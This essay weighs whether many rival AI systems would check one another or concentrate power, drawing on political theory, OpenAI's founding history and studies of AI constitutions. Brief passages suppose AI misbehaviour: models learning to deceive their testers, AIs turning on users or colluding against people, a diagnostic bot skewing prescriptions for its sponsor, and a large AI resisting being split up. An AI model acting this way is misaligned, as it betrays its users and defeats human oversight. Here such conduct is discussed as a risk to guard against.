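# Whether rival AI systems would preserve pluralism or concentrate control

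## What pluralism and a diversity of AIs mean

Pluralism is a state of society in which many independent groups, such as churches, trade unions, companies, newspapers, universities and regional governments, hold real power and can pursue different ends. Artificial intelligence (AI) matters for pluralism because companies and governments are building systems that do a growing part of the work these groups depend on, such as giving advice, drafting documents, writing software and running offices. A few organisations build the most capable systems, and each has its own interests. Some observers expect the rival systems to check one another and so leave room for dissent, while others expect control to pass to the few who own them.

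An AI model is the program at the core of an AI system, and its developer is the organisation that trains it. The sponsor is the company, government or group that pays for the system and decides what it is for. One organisation is often both, as when Google trains a model and builds it into its own search engine. If a health ministry commissions a patient adviser built on OpenAI's model, the ministry is the sponsor and OpenAI is the developer. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. An oligopoly is a market that a few sellers dominate, while a multipolar arrangement has several actors of comparable power, none able to dominate the rest. An oligopoly may not be multipolar, because one seller may be far ahead of the others.

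### What is at stake

Contestation is the ability of people and groups to challenge those in power and sometimes win. For example, a residents' association fighting a city's plan to demolish its street needs someone to read the planning file, a lawyer to take the case, a journalist to take an interest, and perhaps a clerk in the planning office who will mention that a survey is missing. Any of these people can help even if the city doesn't want them to. If AI does all four jobs, the residents' chances depend on whether the AI reads the file fairly, whether the AI lawyer will act against the city, and whether anything in the planning office would still reveal that a survey is missing.

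Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs describe the same dependence at the scale of a state in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. Heads of state have always needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom could turn on them. Ordinary people have had leverage because rulers and employers needed their labour, custom and military service. Loyal AI systems could make both groups dispensable. Following the sociologist Max Weber, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants even when others resist.

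Power becomes concentrated when control over decisions that affect many people shifts to a few actors. In the extreme case, AI lets one actor or a small group acquire great power, they use it to severely disempower most people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. Entrenchment matters most for pluralism because a society that can still contest its rulers can undo other mistakes. The framework describes routes to this outcome but includes no estimates of their probability.

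### The political theory behind the hope

The idea that rivals can protect the public from one another is much older than AI. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), James Madison defended the proposed US Constitution on the assumption that officials would want more power than they should have. He wanted their ambitions to check one another, writing that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." For this to work, he argued, each department of government needs "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others. It should not depend on the others for its pay, because its independence would then be "merely nominal". Its officers also need the legal means to resist encroachment and a personal motive to use them.

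Madison feared oppressive majorities as well as oppressive rulers, and he argued that a large society has so many interests and sects that an unjust majority will seldom form. Both arguments have counterparts in the hope for rival AIs. But Madison called such devices "auxiliary precautions" and held that the primary control on government was its dependence on the people, whereas AI companies do not face elections.

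In the twentieth century the economist John Kenneth Galbraith looked for a similar safeguard in markets. In textbook competition, sellers restrain each other, but by 1952, when Galbraith published *American Capitalism*, giant firms had replaced small ones in much of the economy. According to Econlib, an online economics library, the book argued that large unions offset the power of large firms. Galbraith called this countervailing power, which *Galbraith and Economic Power* (2024) describes as "power on the other side of the market". He also cited large retail chains bargaining with large manufacturers.

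When people speak of AIs checking one another, they can easily confuse competition with countervailing power. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell AI, so their rivalry is ordinary competition. Countervailing power in Galbraith's sense would come from those who buy AI or work under it, such as a group of hospitals negotiating a joint contract or a union of office workers. Galbraith did not leave the growth of such power entirely to chance. Bunk's *The Forgotten Economic Idea Democrats Need to Rediscover* quotes a passage in which he expected liberals to become the party of "the buttressing of weak bargaining positions in the economy".

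*Polyarchy* (1971), by the political scientist Robert Dahl, offers a way to judge whether rivalry among the powerful benefits the public. Dahl rated regimes on how freely opponents can challenge the government, which he called public contestation, and on what share of the population may take part, which he called inclusiveness. Both scales rest on eight guarantees, including freedom to form organisations, free and fair elections and alternative sources of information. Dahl called regimes that score high on both scales polyarchies, and counted about two dozen among the 140 nominally independent countries of 1969.

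A country can rank high on one scale and low on the other. The Soviet Union let everyone vote but allowed almost no opposition. Britain at the end of the eighteenth century had vigorous contestation among the tiny minority who could vote, and Dahl called regimes of this type competitive oligarchies. If five AI companies competed hard to sell to ministries and banks while everyone else had neither access nor a say, the result would be close to a competitive oligarchy.

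These theories share a weak point, which critics of pluralism found long before AI. Arthur Bentley, whose 1908 book inspired much of the American theory of interest groups, described a town where a few owners of heavy wagons were ruining the roads. Bentley thought the mass of taxpayers was "bound to win" in the end, even if many of them never heard of the dispute. The political scientist David Truman added that unorganised people form "potential groups", which would organise if special interests went too far, and that lobbies stay moderate for fear of this.

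E. E. Schattschneider found the range of existing groups "amazingly narrow". The flaw in the pluralist heaven, he wrote, is that "the heavenly chorus sings with a strong upper-class accent". In *The Unheavenly Chorus*, Kay Schlozman, Sidney Verba and Henry Brady later gathered evidence on individuals and lobbies active in Washington and found large and persistent class differences in political voice.

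The economist Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), explained why so few interests are organized. Suppose a change in the law is worth *B* in total to a group of *n* equal members, and a successful campaign for it costs *c*. Each member receives *B/n* whether or not they helped, so paying for the campaign alone makes sense only if *B/n* is greater than *c*. Let *B* be $100 million and *c* be $1 million. In an industry of five firms, each firm stands to gain $20 million, so any one of them would pay for the campaign. Among ten million users, each stands to gain $10, so nobody pays, even though the total gain is the same. Bentley's taxpayers are in the same position as the users.

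Large groups organise when they can offer members something that outsiders do not get, or can compel people to join, as unions do when membership is a condition of the job. Consumers mostly lack such tools. Olson's later encyclopedia entry *collective action* (2008) observes that no major country has most of its consumers in an organisation that works mainly for them. His argument is strongest for people who weigh what they personally stand to gain or lose. He left the study of mass movements, whose members often act from devotion, largely to psychology.

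The inequality has two consequences for AI. First, cheap AI could lower *c*. If a capable assistant could run an effective campaign for $5, a single user would find it worth paying for. But the opposing firms would have the same assistant and far more money to spend on it, so the gain to users is uncertain. Second, rival AI developers might collude, cooperating at the expense of the people their rivalry should protect. Olson held that when only a few firms share a market that newcomers find hard to enter, they have both a reason and an opportunity to bargain until they reach the outcome that is best for them jointly. Four or five frontier developers would be rivals in Madison's sense, but they would also be few enough to bargain in this way.

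### Four meanings of "many AIs"

People who hope for a diversity of AIs can mean different things by it. The plainest meaning is that several companies and governments each pay for their own systems and direct them to their own ends. The nearest parallel is Madison's argument that each branch of government should have a will of its own.

The number of sponsors does not determine how many sets of values the models have. Developers train a model towards a particular character, and some publish an AI constitution, also called a model spec, which states the values and conduct they intend it to have. Five sponsors could write nearly identical constitutions. A single sponsor could also offer a conservative model, a socialist one and a Catholic one, and could withdraw all three at once.

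AI models depend on chips, data centres and government permission, so "many AIs" can also mean many independent suppliers. Most developers rent at least some of their computing from cloud companies, and Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Madison's warning about pay applies almost word for word to a developer that cannot run its model without a rival's data centres, or without a licence that a minister can revoke. Such a developer may be independent in name only.

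Finally, the phrase can mean wide access, so that ordinary people and small groups can use powerful AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in June 2026 for distributing AI broadly rather than letting a handful of companies or governments control it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). Access alone is compatible with a monopoly, since everyone could use one company's assistant. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, give more secure access because the developer cannot take them back. But users who don't retrain such a model all inherit the same developer's choices.

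### Three countries with five companies each

Three imaginary countries, Ardenia, Belmar and Corvia, each have five AI companies, and each company serves a fifth of its country's users. In each country, a residents' association wants AI help with a lawsuit against the government. Any given company's model has a 30 per cent chance of refusing or of giving advice too slanted to be useful. This figure is invented, since only the comparison between the countries matters.

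In Ardenia the companies have different owners, different suppliers and models with different values, so one company's refusal makes another's no more or less likely. The association can ask each company in turn, and it gets no help only if all five refuse. The chance of that is 0.3 to the fifth power, or 0.24 per cent.

Belmar's companies also have separate owners and suppliers, but they trained their models on much the same material and towards much the same values, so the models give the same answers and all refuse if one does. The association has a 30 per cent chance of finding no help, the same as if Belmar had only one company.

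Corvia's models are as varied as Ardenia's, but all five run in one cloud company's data centres, under a government licence. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the government orders the company to cut off help with lawsuits of this kind. The association then has a 30.2 per cent chance of getting no help, which includes the rare case where no order comes but all five models refuse anyway.

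| | Ardenia | Belmar | Corvia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sum of squared market shares | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance of finding no help | 0.24% | 30% | 30.2% |
| The same chance with ten companies | 0.0006% | 30% | 30.0% |

Competition authorities measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares. It is no better than a simple count at telling the three countries apart. Doubling the number of companies has almost no effect in Belmar or Corvia. To distinguish the countries, an observer would have to ask all five models the same contested questions, then trace who owns the data centres and who can revoke the licences.

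Real markets probably lie somewhere between Ardenia and Belmar, and even a little sameness makes it much more likely that no model will help. Suppose Ardenia's models all gave the same answer on one question in ten and answered independently on the rest. The chance of finding no help would rise from 0.24 per cent to about 3.2 per cent, roughly thirteen times as high, and nearly all of it would come from that one question in ten. A shared bias is a slant that all competing AIs have, so switching between them does not remove it. The table also leaves out access. If Ardenia's companies sold only to ministries and banks, the residents could not use any of the models.

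### Who builds frontier models in late 2026

Alphabet's Google pays for its Gemini models itself, and Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, also funds its own models. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it listed on the stock market in June 2026, owns the developer xAI. The leading Chinese developers include the internet company Alibaba, DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, and the start-up Moonshot. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Japanese investor SoftBank owns about 13 per cent of OpenAI, and in a funding round in February 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia put in $30 billion and Amazon $50 billion, part of it conditional on milestones, the Russian site iXBT reported in *SoftBank вложил в OpenAI последний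 транш в 10 миллиардов 1 октября* (2026). Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in 2021, and its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Its seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, while a separate trust can elect or remove a majority of the board, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026). Amazon, which has thus invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, owns 14.7 per cent of Anthropic and Google owns 13.7 per cent, all in non-voting shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Both companies also rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell AI that competes with it, Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Amazon and Google will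 own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*.

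## The case that rival AIs would check one another

Developers that rent chips from their competitors and have them as shareholders are some way from what the first advocates of rival AIs had in mind. Around 2009, a writer for the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, knew of no earlier or more influential statement of the idea than *Mind Children* (1988), by the roboticist Hans Moravec. On this view, making superhuman AI safe means raising good individuals and organising them into good societies, as parents and citizens have always had to do.

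### From Moravec to OpenAI

In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Moravec described a society in which automated companies would police one another. By about 2050, he expected, fully automated companies would produce almost everything, and people would live on the taxes those companies paid. Voters would control the companies by writing corporate law, including human rights, into their software. A company might still go wrong through accident or malice, so "police" clauses would lead the others to act against it together, by refusing it services or even by force. Antitrust clauses would make an overgrown company split into competitors.

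Rivalry in this scheme is a backup to law. Moravec expected far more diversity in outer space, where companies and altered humans could escape Earth's laws and redesign themselves at will, but he thought a being that fell behind its neighbours would probably "be eaten". He also foresaw a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny", in a passage from organism.earth's collection of his quotations.

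The physicist and science-fiction writer David Brin generalizes the idea into a theory he calls reciprocal accountability. He argues that everyone is deluded about something, leaders especially, and that people are bad at finding their own errors, while their rivals are good at it and enjoy it. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, he says that priests preached at tyrants for thousands of years without much effect. Some societies then made their elites compete in markets, democracy, science, courts and sport, which he thinks restrained the powerful better than preaching had. Brin expects ethical codes inside AIs to fail as sermons did, because a clever AI will interpret its code the way a lawyer would. "The answer is not fewer AI," he writes. "It is to have more of them!"

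OpenAI's founders came to a similar view because they were worried about Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduce the exchange. A month later Altman proposed a lab that would use AI for "individual empowerment", which he called the "distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Musk feared what he called the "one mind to rule the world philosophy" of Google's AI lab, DeepMind.

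OpenAI's founders discussed over dinner whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones, and decided in favour of many, according to a biography of Musk quoted in Philip Greenspun's blog post *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) reports that OpenAI's website said AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and as widely distributed as safety allowed. In an interview quoted by the electronics magazine Elektor, Altman said that "many, many AIs" would stop the occasional bad actor, much as ordinary decent people jointly contain a Dr. Evil. Greg Brockman, another founder, gave a fact-checker the same reason in March 2016, on the condition that the many agents have "about the same capabilities". He also declined to claim that OpenAI had all the answers.

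Altman's email of June 2015 proposed putting five people in charge of the technology, including Musk, Bill Gates and himself, which seems inconsistent with the rest of the plan. The five would decide what was "for the good of the world" when that was not obvious.

### What became of the openness

Openness was supposed to keep power from concentrating in OpenAI itself, since anyone could build on the work it gave away. The journalist Steven Levy reported in *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers From Taking Over* (2015) that the lab had vowed to make its results public and its patents royalty-free. The founders had reservations from the start. Three weeks before the launch, Altman planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of anything that might endanger humanity.

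In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is blacked out in the archive, sent Musk *Should AI Be Open*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander feared that openness would give a dangerous AI to anyone with enough computers. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that as AI came closer "it will make sense to start being less open". He explained that the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that the company need not share the science, though sharing helped with recruitment for the time being. Musk answered "Yup". So within a month of the launch, the founders had privately settled on a narrower promise than the one they had made in public.

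OpenAI did become less open. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and the details of its training data. Greenspun asked a friend at OpenAI whether he could download the source code and tinker with it, and the friend laughed. In August 2025 OpenAI published two open-weight models but kept its strongest ones closed. The broad distribution that Altman still defends is now mostly permission to use OpenAI's models, and OpenAI can withdraw that permission.

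One company abandoned its plan, but that doesn't refute the argument behind it, which others have taken up. The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam contrasts a "Singleton" future, in which the most trustworthy people build one supremely powerful AI, with a "Plural" one, in which almost everyone has access to many. He puts the burden of proof on the Singleton's defenders, arguing that their fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments, while the fear of concentrated power rests on more than a century of history. His argument is persuasive about dictators but less so about AI accidents and misuse. No earlier technology gave ordinary people abilities of this kind, so history provides little evidence for either side.

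*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, argues only that people should stop assuming a "unipolar" world, with one organisation in control of advanced AI, is the safe choice. It accepts that a world of many AIs carries serious risks, including dangerous technology in many hands and rivals whose self-interest traps them all in a bad outcome, but argues that the risks of a unipolar world get less attention.

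### How the checking would work

Brin's main reason for having AIs watch other AIs is speed. In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (*Wired*, 2023), he argued that soon only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs lying or cheating. He borrows the identity consultant Guy Huntington's example of a diagnostic "MedBot" that reads patients' data and whose functions may change within seconds. Suppose that MedBot's sponsor has a deal with a drug maker, and MedBot prescribes the drug to 11 per cent of patients when only 10 per cent should have it. Each prescription looks reasonable by itself. An auditor would need about 7,000 cases to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. A doctor checking 50 records a day would need nearly seven months of working days, and by then MedBot might have changed. Another AI could do it in an afternoon, but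 it would still need the hospital's permission to see the records and a sound figure for how many patients ought to get the drug. An AI auditor trained on the same slanted sources as MedBot would have the wrong figure too.

An auditor also needs a reason to speak up, and rivals have a stronger one than civil servants because they can win the culprit's customers. Suppose five equal companies share an industry's profit of $5 billion a year. If one loses all its business after a scandal, each of the other four gains $250 million a year, so any of them would spend $10 million on the investigation. With a hundred equal companies, each survivor would gain only about half a million, and nobody would investigate. This is Olson's collective action problem again, and it is a problem for the advocates, since the small numbers that make exposure worthwhile also make collusion easy. A company with the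 same fault as its rival has a further reason to keep quiet.

Brin proposes rewarding AI whistle-blowers directly. An AI that helped to stop wrongdoing would get more memory, more processing power or access to physical resources, so its reward would no longer depend on market share. But someone has to decide whether each accusation is true, or AIs will earn rewards by falsely accusing one another.

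Altman's Dr. Evil argument relies on defenders having tools as good as the attackers'. It is strongest in software security. A bank and a thief may use the same AI to look for flaws in the bank's software, but the bank can look first and can read the source code. To increase this advantage, *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests giving the public earlier access to new models, because outsiders keep finding faults that a company's own testers missed; paying bounties for flaws that AIs discover; and requiring the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, to disclose vulnerabilities in American companies' products that it has found or bought. Equal tools help defenders less when an attack spreads faster than they can deploy a fix. A bank can often patch its software within days, but a vaccine takes months to reach everyone, which is why others want dangerous capabilities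 in fewer hands.

Users can also leave. A law firm that learns its AI supplier has been leaking drafts can switch within a week, while a complaint to a regulator might take a year. In Moravec's economy, only companies that offer something customers want earn enough to survive. Brin proposes that customers refuse to deal with any AI that will not prove its identity, and he expects such refusals to spread faster than parliaments can legislate. But companies can leave too, and Moravec predicted that communities that taxed them too heavily would drive them away. Users may also never want to switch if, as he expected, companies competing for customers build ever better models of human psychology and come to steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers".

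The last mechanism is separation, so that no single failure or captured developer decides everything. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* models this on seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). Each program running on seL4 can touch only the parts of the machine for which it holds explicit permission, so a hacker who breaks into one program gets only that program's permissions. seL4's engineers proved this isolation mathematically, and autonomous systems running on it withstood a challenge by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The same reasoning applies to institutions. If one organisation controls all advanced AI, spies and extortionists have a single target, ruthless people inside it compete for the top job, and fewer outsiders test whether its AI is deceiving it. Rival powers may also attack first if they expect it to take over.

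seL4 is a better example than the essay makes of it. The programs can be as unreliable as you like because the kernel is not: one trusted component keeps all the others apart. Separation among AIs may likewise need something that enforces it.

Suppose five developers work independently and each has a 10 per cent chance of building an AI that turns against its users. The chance that all five do so is 0.001 per cent, but the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent. Having many developers therefore helps a great deal when one good AI is enough, say to give a dissident honest advice, but is dangerous when one bad AI is enough to do irreparable harm. Much of the disagreement between advocates of many AIs and advocates of few arises because they have different situations in mind.

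### What the advocates ask for

Brin thinks AIs can check one another only if they are individuals. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023), a blog post that followed the *Wired* essay, he says that rivalry among the most powerful AIs is impossible while a corporation or a politburo controls them. He describes AI in the hands of a few giants, such as Microsoft, Google, China and OpenAI, as close to feudalism. Anyone who uses his argument to defend today's market has to explain why Google and Anthropic can stand in for the independent AIs he asked for. To address the same problem, OpenAI's founders proposed instead to make each AI the extension of one person.

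Nobody can hold an AI to account unless they can identify it, but an AI can copy itself endlessly and identity codes can be forged. Brin therefore wants every AI above some level of ability to keep a "Soul Kernel" in one specific piece of computer memory. The AI could work anywhere, but customers and rivals could query the kernel to check its identity. A weaker AI would need a stronger one to vouch for it. An AI could lose its kernel through a lawsuit, or because the computer's owner disowned it, and would then have to find another host or become an outlaw. This would give computer owners a great deal of power, and large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google could end up deciding between them which AIs are accepted as legitimate.

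The AIs must also be roughly equal, but in most competitions the winners grow. Moravec's companies would divide automatically. Brin would let a large, well-behaved AI reproduce by splitting into smaller ones that keep competing. He admits that this part "could be tricky", since a successful AI may prefer to stay whole and would be well placed to resist.

In the 2023 post, Brin agreed with a reader of his blog that "Competitive games need rules and referees", adding that this was his point. He had already complained in a 2016 post of the "rampant misinterpretation" that the economist Friedrich Hayek favoured zero regulation. In *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (2026) he went further, writing that some entity has to create the regulations or every competitive system "quickly dissolves and fails".

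His five arenas support his claim, though not equally. Sport could hardly work without officials who are independent of both teams. In court, opposing lawyers expose the holes in each other's cases, but a judge controls the evidence and the state enforces the verdict. Markets run without supervision most of the time because buyers and sellers want to deal again, but they need the state to guard against fraud and monopoly. Science depends least on an outside referee. The people who review a paper are often its author's competitors, and a laboratory that doubts a result can repeat the experiment. No authority has to decide who is right, although universities and funding bodies still fund the research and investigate fraud.

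No higher authority enforces the rules of a democracy. A defeated government leaves office because judges, officials, soldiers and voters would otherwise desert it. Enforcement therefore depends on thousands of people, each of whom must be able to refuse an order. Stead and Hobbs fear that loyal AIs could replace these people.

If the comparison holds, rival AIs should check one another best where anyone can check the answer, as in science. Anyone can see whether a program passes its tests or a forecast comes true. It is harder to settle whether a summary of a planning dispute is slanted against the residents. Like a foul in football, that is a matter of judgment, and an AI accused of slanting the summary will dispute it.

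Brin wants AIs to police AIs because human institutions move at "a sloth/snail rate", yet he needs an institution to police the contest. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because legislators could slowly settle what counts as proof of identity and what a whistle-blower earns, and leave the detecting to machines, much as football associations change the rules about once a year and referees apply them in seconds. Brin also suggests that the AIs themselves might create "just barely enough overmind" to regulate their competition. He notes that the Chinese Communist Party also believes in a small group at the top that oversees competition below, and he thinks it is failing because too much power sits at the top. He proposes no way to keep the overmind to the minimum needed.

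### Do checks and balances work that well among people?

Readers of LessWrong, a forum much concerned with AI risk, attacked an early version of Brin's proposal in *Friendlier AI through politics*, around 2009. One commenter thought it important to ask whether competing AIs could be safer than one carefully built AI, but found Brin's answer unsound because it presumed that democracy always works. The commenter wrote that Americans revere their checks and balances but have never examined them, and that the American system had decayed into two parties, while "We want more than 2 AIs." The commenter also proposed that American politics was less a balance than a food chain, with rich Republicans as predators, rich Democrats as parasites and most people as prey. The evidence was a count of 20 large donors, which is far too few to support the claim. The commenter was also wrong that democracy had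 gone unexamined, since Dahl had compared the world's regimes decades earlier.

The worry about idealisation is still reasonable, and Brin's best answer is to concede that checks and balances are flawed. "Does this newer method work as well as it should? Hell no!" he writes in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, but he claims that it works better than everything else people have tried. In January 2026 he described democracy and markets as under constant threat from "oligarchic cheaters". His argument requires only that checks and balances work better than rule by kings, and he has a strong case for that.

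The narrowing to two parties is also less worrying than it sounds. It results in large part from the American rule that each district elects a single winner. The Netherlands, which allocates parliamentary seats in proportion to votes, has more than a dozen parties. Lawmakers can therefore influence how many rivals survive, and even two parties can remove each other from office.

Another LessWrong commenter raised a problem that comparisons with kings do not address. Brin's AIs contend "politely, and under civil rules", so they must already refrain from using force on one another. Anyone who knows how to build such AIs has solved much of the safety problem that rivalry was supposed to solve. Michael Anissimov, a writer on AI, objected that an AI need not care about an invitation to join civilisation, because the instincts that make people respond to one took millions of years to evolve. The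 Foresight Institute's writer accepted this but answered that the plan does not depend on gratitude, because belonging to a civilisation brings such advantages that a rational AI would have no choice but to join.

That answer holds as long as no AI can do better by seizing what it wants and the AIs do not side with one another against people. Rough equality among humans takes almost no effort, since even a dictator has to sleep and can't outthink everyone else combined, but among AIs someone would have to maintain it.

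## The case for AIs with many different values

Brin and OpenAI's founders wanted many AIs so that no single one could dominate. Yet five equally strong AIs with the same outlook would leave people with only one kind of adviser, as in Belmar. Some writers therefore care more about how many sets of values AIs have than about how many companies build them. Their view has roots in Isaiah Berlin's argument that goods such as freedom and equality conflict and that no calculation can reconcile them all. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System* recounts the argument that enforcing a single moral framework therefore ends in coercion.

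### How a constitution shapes a model

Joe Carlsmith, who helped write the constitution of Anthropic's Claude, sees an AI constitution as at minimum a statement of its developer's intentions, according to Lawfare, a US publication on law and security. The document affects a model only through training. In Constitutional AI, the method that Anthropic introduced, a model drafts an answer, criticises it in the light of a written principle and revises it. The model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, and further training makes such answers more likely. Otherwise, people would do most of this rating.

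Anthropic's first constitution, from 2023, was a list of principles taken from sources such as the UN Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. Its January 2026 replacement, *Claude's Constitution*, runs to about 80 pages and gives reasons for the values it sets out. Anthropic includes the text in Claude's training data and has models write simulated conversations that apply it, according to Techzine's *Anthropic publishes new constitution for AI model Claude*. *Claude's Constitution* describes itself as the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude, and concedes that Claude's behaviour may fall short of that vision.

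*A Thousand AI Constitutions* (2026), a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that each frontier developer should create many kinds of AI from many constitutions instead of writing a single constitution. It claims that this would reduce risk, increase political legitimacy, produce "emergent value" and avoid value lock-in, a state in which one set of values becomes fixed and very hard to change.

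### Spreading the risk

Using many constitutions spreads risk, much as owning many shares does for an investor. Suppose each constitution has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw that nobody notices before release. A developer that trains all its AIs on one constitution has a 1 per cent chance of giving every user a flawed AI. With 1,000 constitutions and independent flaws, some will almost certainly be flawed, but usually only about ten. The average number of users with a flawed AI is the same either way, so diversification replaces a small chance of failing everyone with a near-certainty of failing a few. As with many independent developers, that is good if the flaw is bad advice about debt, which users of sound versions can expose, but terrible if a single flawed version could help someone start an epidemic.

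The flaws may not be independent either, because one company's versions would probably start from the same pre-trained model and go through the same training process. If that process happens to reward deceiving the testers, a thousand versions with different constitutions could all learn to deceive. Varying the constitutions protects users mainly against mistakes in the constitutions.

Having more AI constitutions also leaves more room for extreme ones. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) accepts that developers can already train AIs to share the values of a degrowth environmentalist, a one-party state's official or a devout traditionalist, but argues against doing so. It proposes minimum standards of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness for every AI, and allows variety among AIs that meet them. A company could then offer a Catholic AI and a socialist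 AI, but not an AI that denied a well-documented famine.

Minimum standards of this kind are compatible with many different AI constitutions and answer much of the objection. The requirement to obey the law is the weakest of them, because an AI that followed it in a one-party state would have to help the censors. Whoever writes the standards also gains some power over every AI that adopts them, though less than the author of a complete constitution has.

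### Serving people who disagree

The argument from legitimacy is that people have more reason to accept AI's influence if some AI reflects their values. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing models reflect people's values. They gave the same ten dilemmas to 1,649 American adults and 23 frontier models. Each dilemma set two of five values against each other: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. In one, a user with little savings has had a bad day at work and wants a resignation letter, effective immediately. Writing the letter counts as respecting autonomy, while first going through the user's savings and health insurance counts as helpfulness. Each person and model faced every dilemma twice, with the options reversed the second time, and only consistent choices counted.

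Of the participants, 33 per cent put safety first, 23 per cent honesty, 19 per cent autonomy, 18 per cent helpfulness and 8 per cent equity. None of the 23 models put autonomy or helpfulness first, so 37 per cent of the participants had a top value that no model shared. Seven models put equity first, the least common top value among the participants.

The 37 per cent figure depends partly on labels, since many people would call the talk about savings paternalistic rather than helpful. The participants came from one online panel in one country, and the test covered only the models' default behaviour, which users can change if they know what to ask for. Still, the result is evidence that large groups can go unserved even when many models are available.

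Mitic and colleagues then asked which models would serve these people best. They gave each person and each model weights on the five values, adding up to 1, and scored how well a model suited a person by multiplying their two weights for each value and adding the products. A menu of two models, one devoted to honesty and one to autonomy, fell 0.074 short of the ideal score on average, while all 23 models together fell 0.140 short.

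However, the formula favours extreme models. If a user puts a weight of 0.3 on autonomy and 0.175 on each of the other values, an AI with the same weights scores about 0.21, while an AI that puts all its weight on autonomy scores 0.3. Few people would want the second AI as an adviser. When Mitic and colleagues instead scored models by their similarity to the user, the best small menu consisted of three models with more moderate values. They still found that a few distinct models can do better than two dozen similar ones, which suggests that a thousand constitutions may be far more than anyone needs.

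A thousand constitutions would also be expensive, because each needs its own safety tests, documentation and monitoring, however few people use it. Developers therefore prefer a middle position that they can defend against critics on every side. But offering only a few models leaves some people worse off. With three models, devoted to safety, honesty and autonomy, the average shortfall dropped to 0.032, but the shortfall for people who put equity first rose from 0.175 to 0.215. Mitic and colleagues suggest that developers share the cost of safety work, as makers of quite different aircraft share incident reporting and independent certification.

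### A constitution by public vote

Developers could also seek legitimacy by letting the public write the values. Anthropic tried this on a small scale with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, and *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the result. The researchers recruited 1,002 Americans who resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and region, leaving out people who had never heard of generative AI. The participants cast 38,252 votes on statements about how a chatbot should behave and submitted 1,127 statements of their own. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant entries, which left 275.

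Software sorted the voters into two groups by their pattern of answers. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the estimated share of one group that agreed by the share of the other, so that a majority could not outvote a minority. If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agreed with a statement, it scored 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers chose that cut-off to leave 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. About half the concepts in the public's version and Anthropic's overlapped, but the public's put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities.

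The team then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained why scientists accept that it happened, while the other model refused to answer. But on political questions, its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar than the other model's to the opinions of every group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined more often to give an opinion.

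A representative sample did not produce a representative model, partly because statements were selected by consensus. The statements that Anthropic lists as failing for lack of consensus include one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Two constitutions could have accommodated both, and advocates of many constitutions want to give people a choice where they differ in this way.

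Anthropic credits its own staff, outside contributors and several Claude models for Claude's present constitution, which did not come from a public vote. Other researchers have developed the idea of public participation further. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) derives principles from the reasons and values that people state. *Living constitutions* (2026) sets out a process for the public to write and keep amending the constitution of a national model. In simulations, the process withstood a considerable number of bad-faith participants, as long as enough of the others acted in good faith. Software agents played all the participants, so the result is weaker evidence than the earlier trial with real voters.

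*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that a representative council of 100 people select three constitutions from a pool, which would give the public a say while preserving variety.

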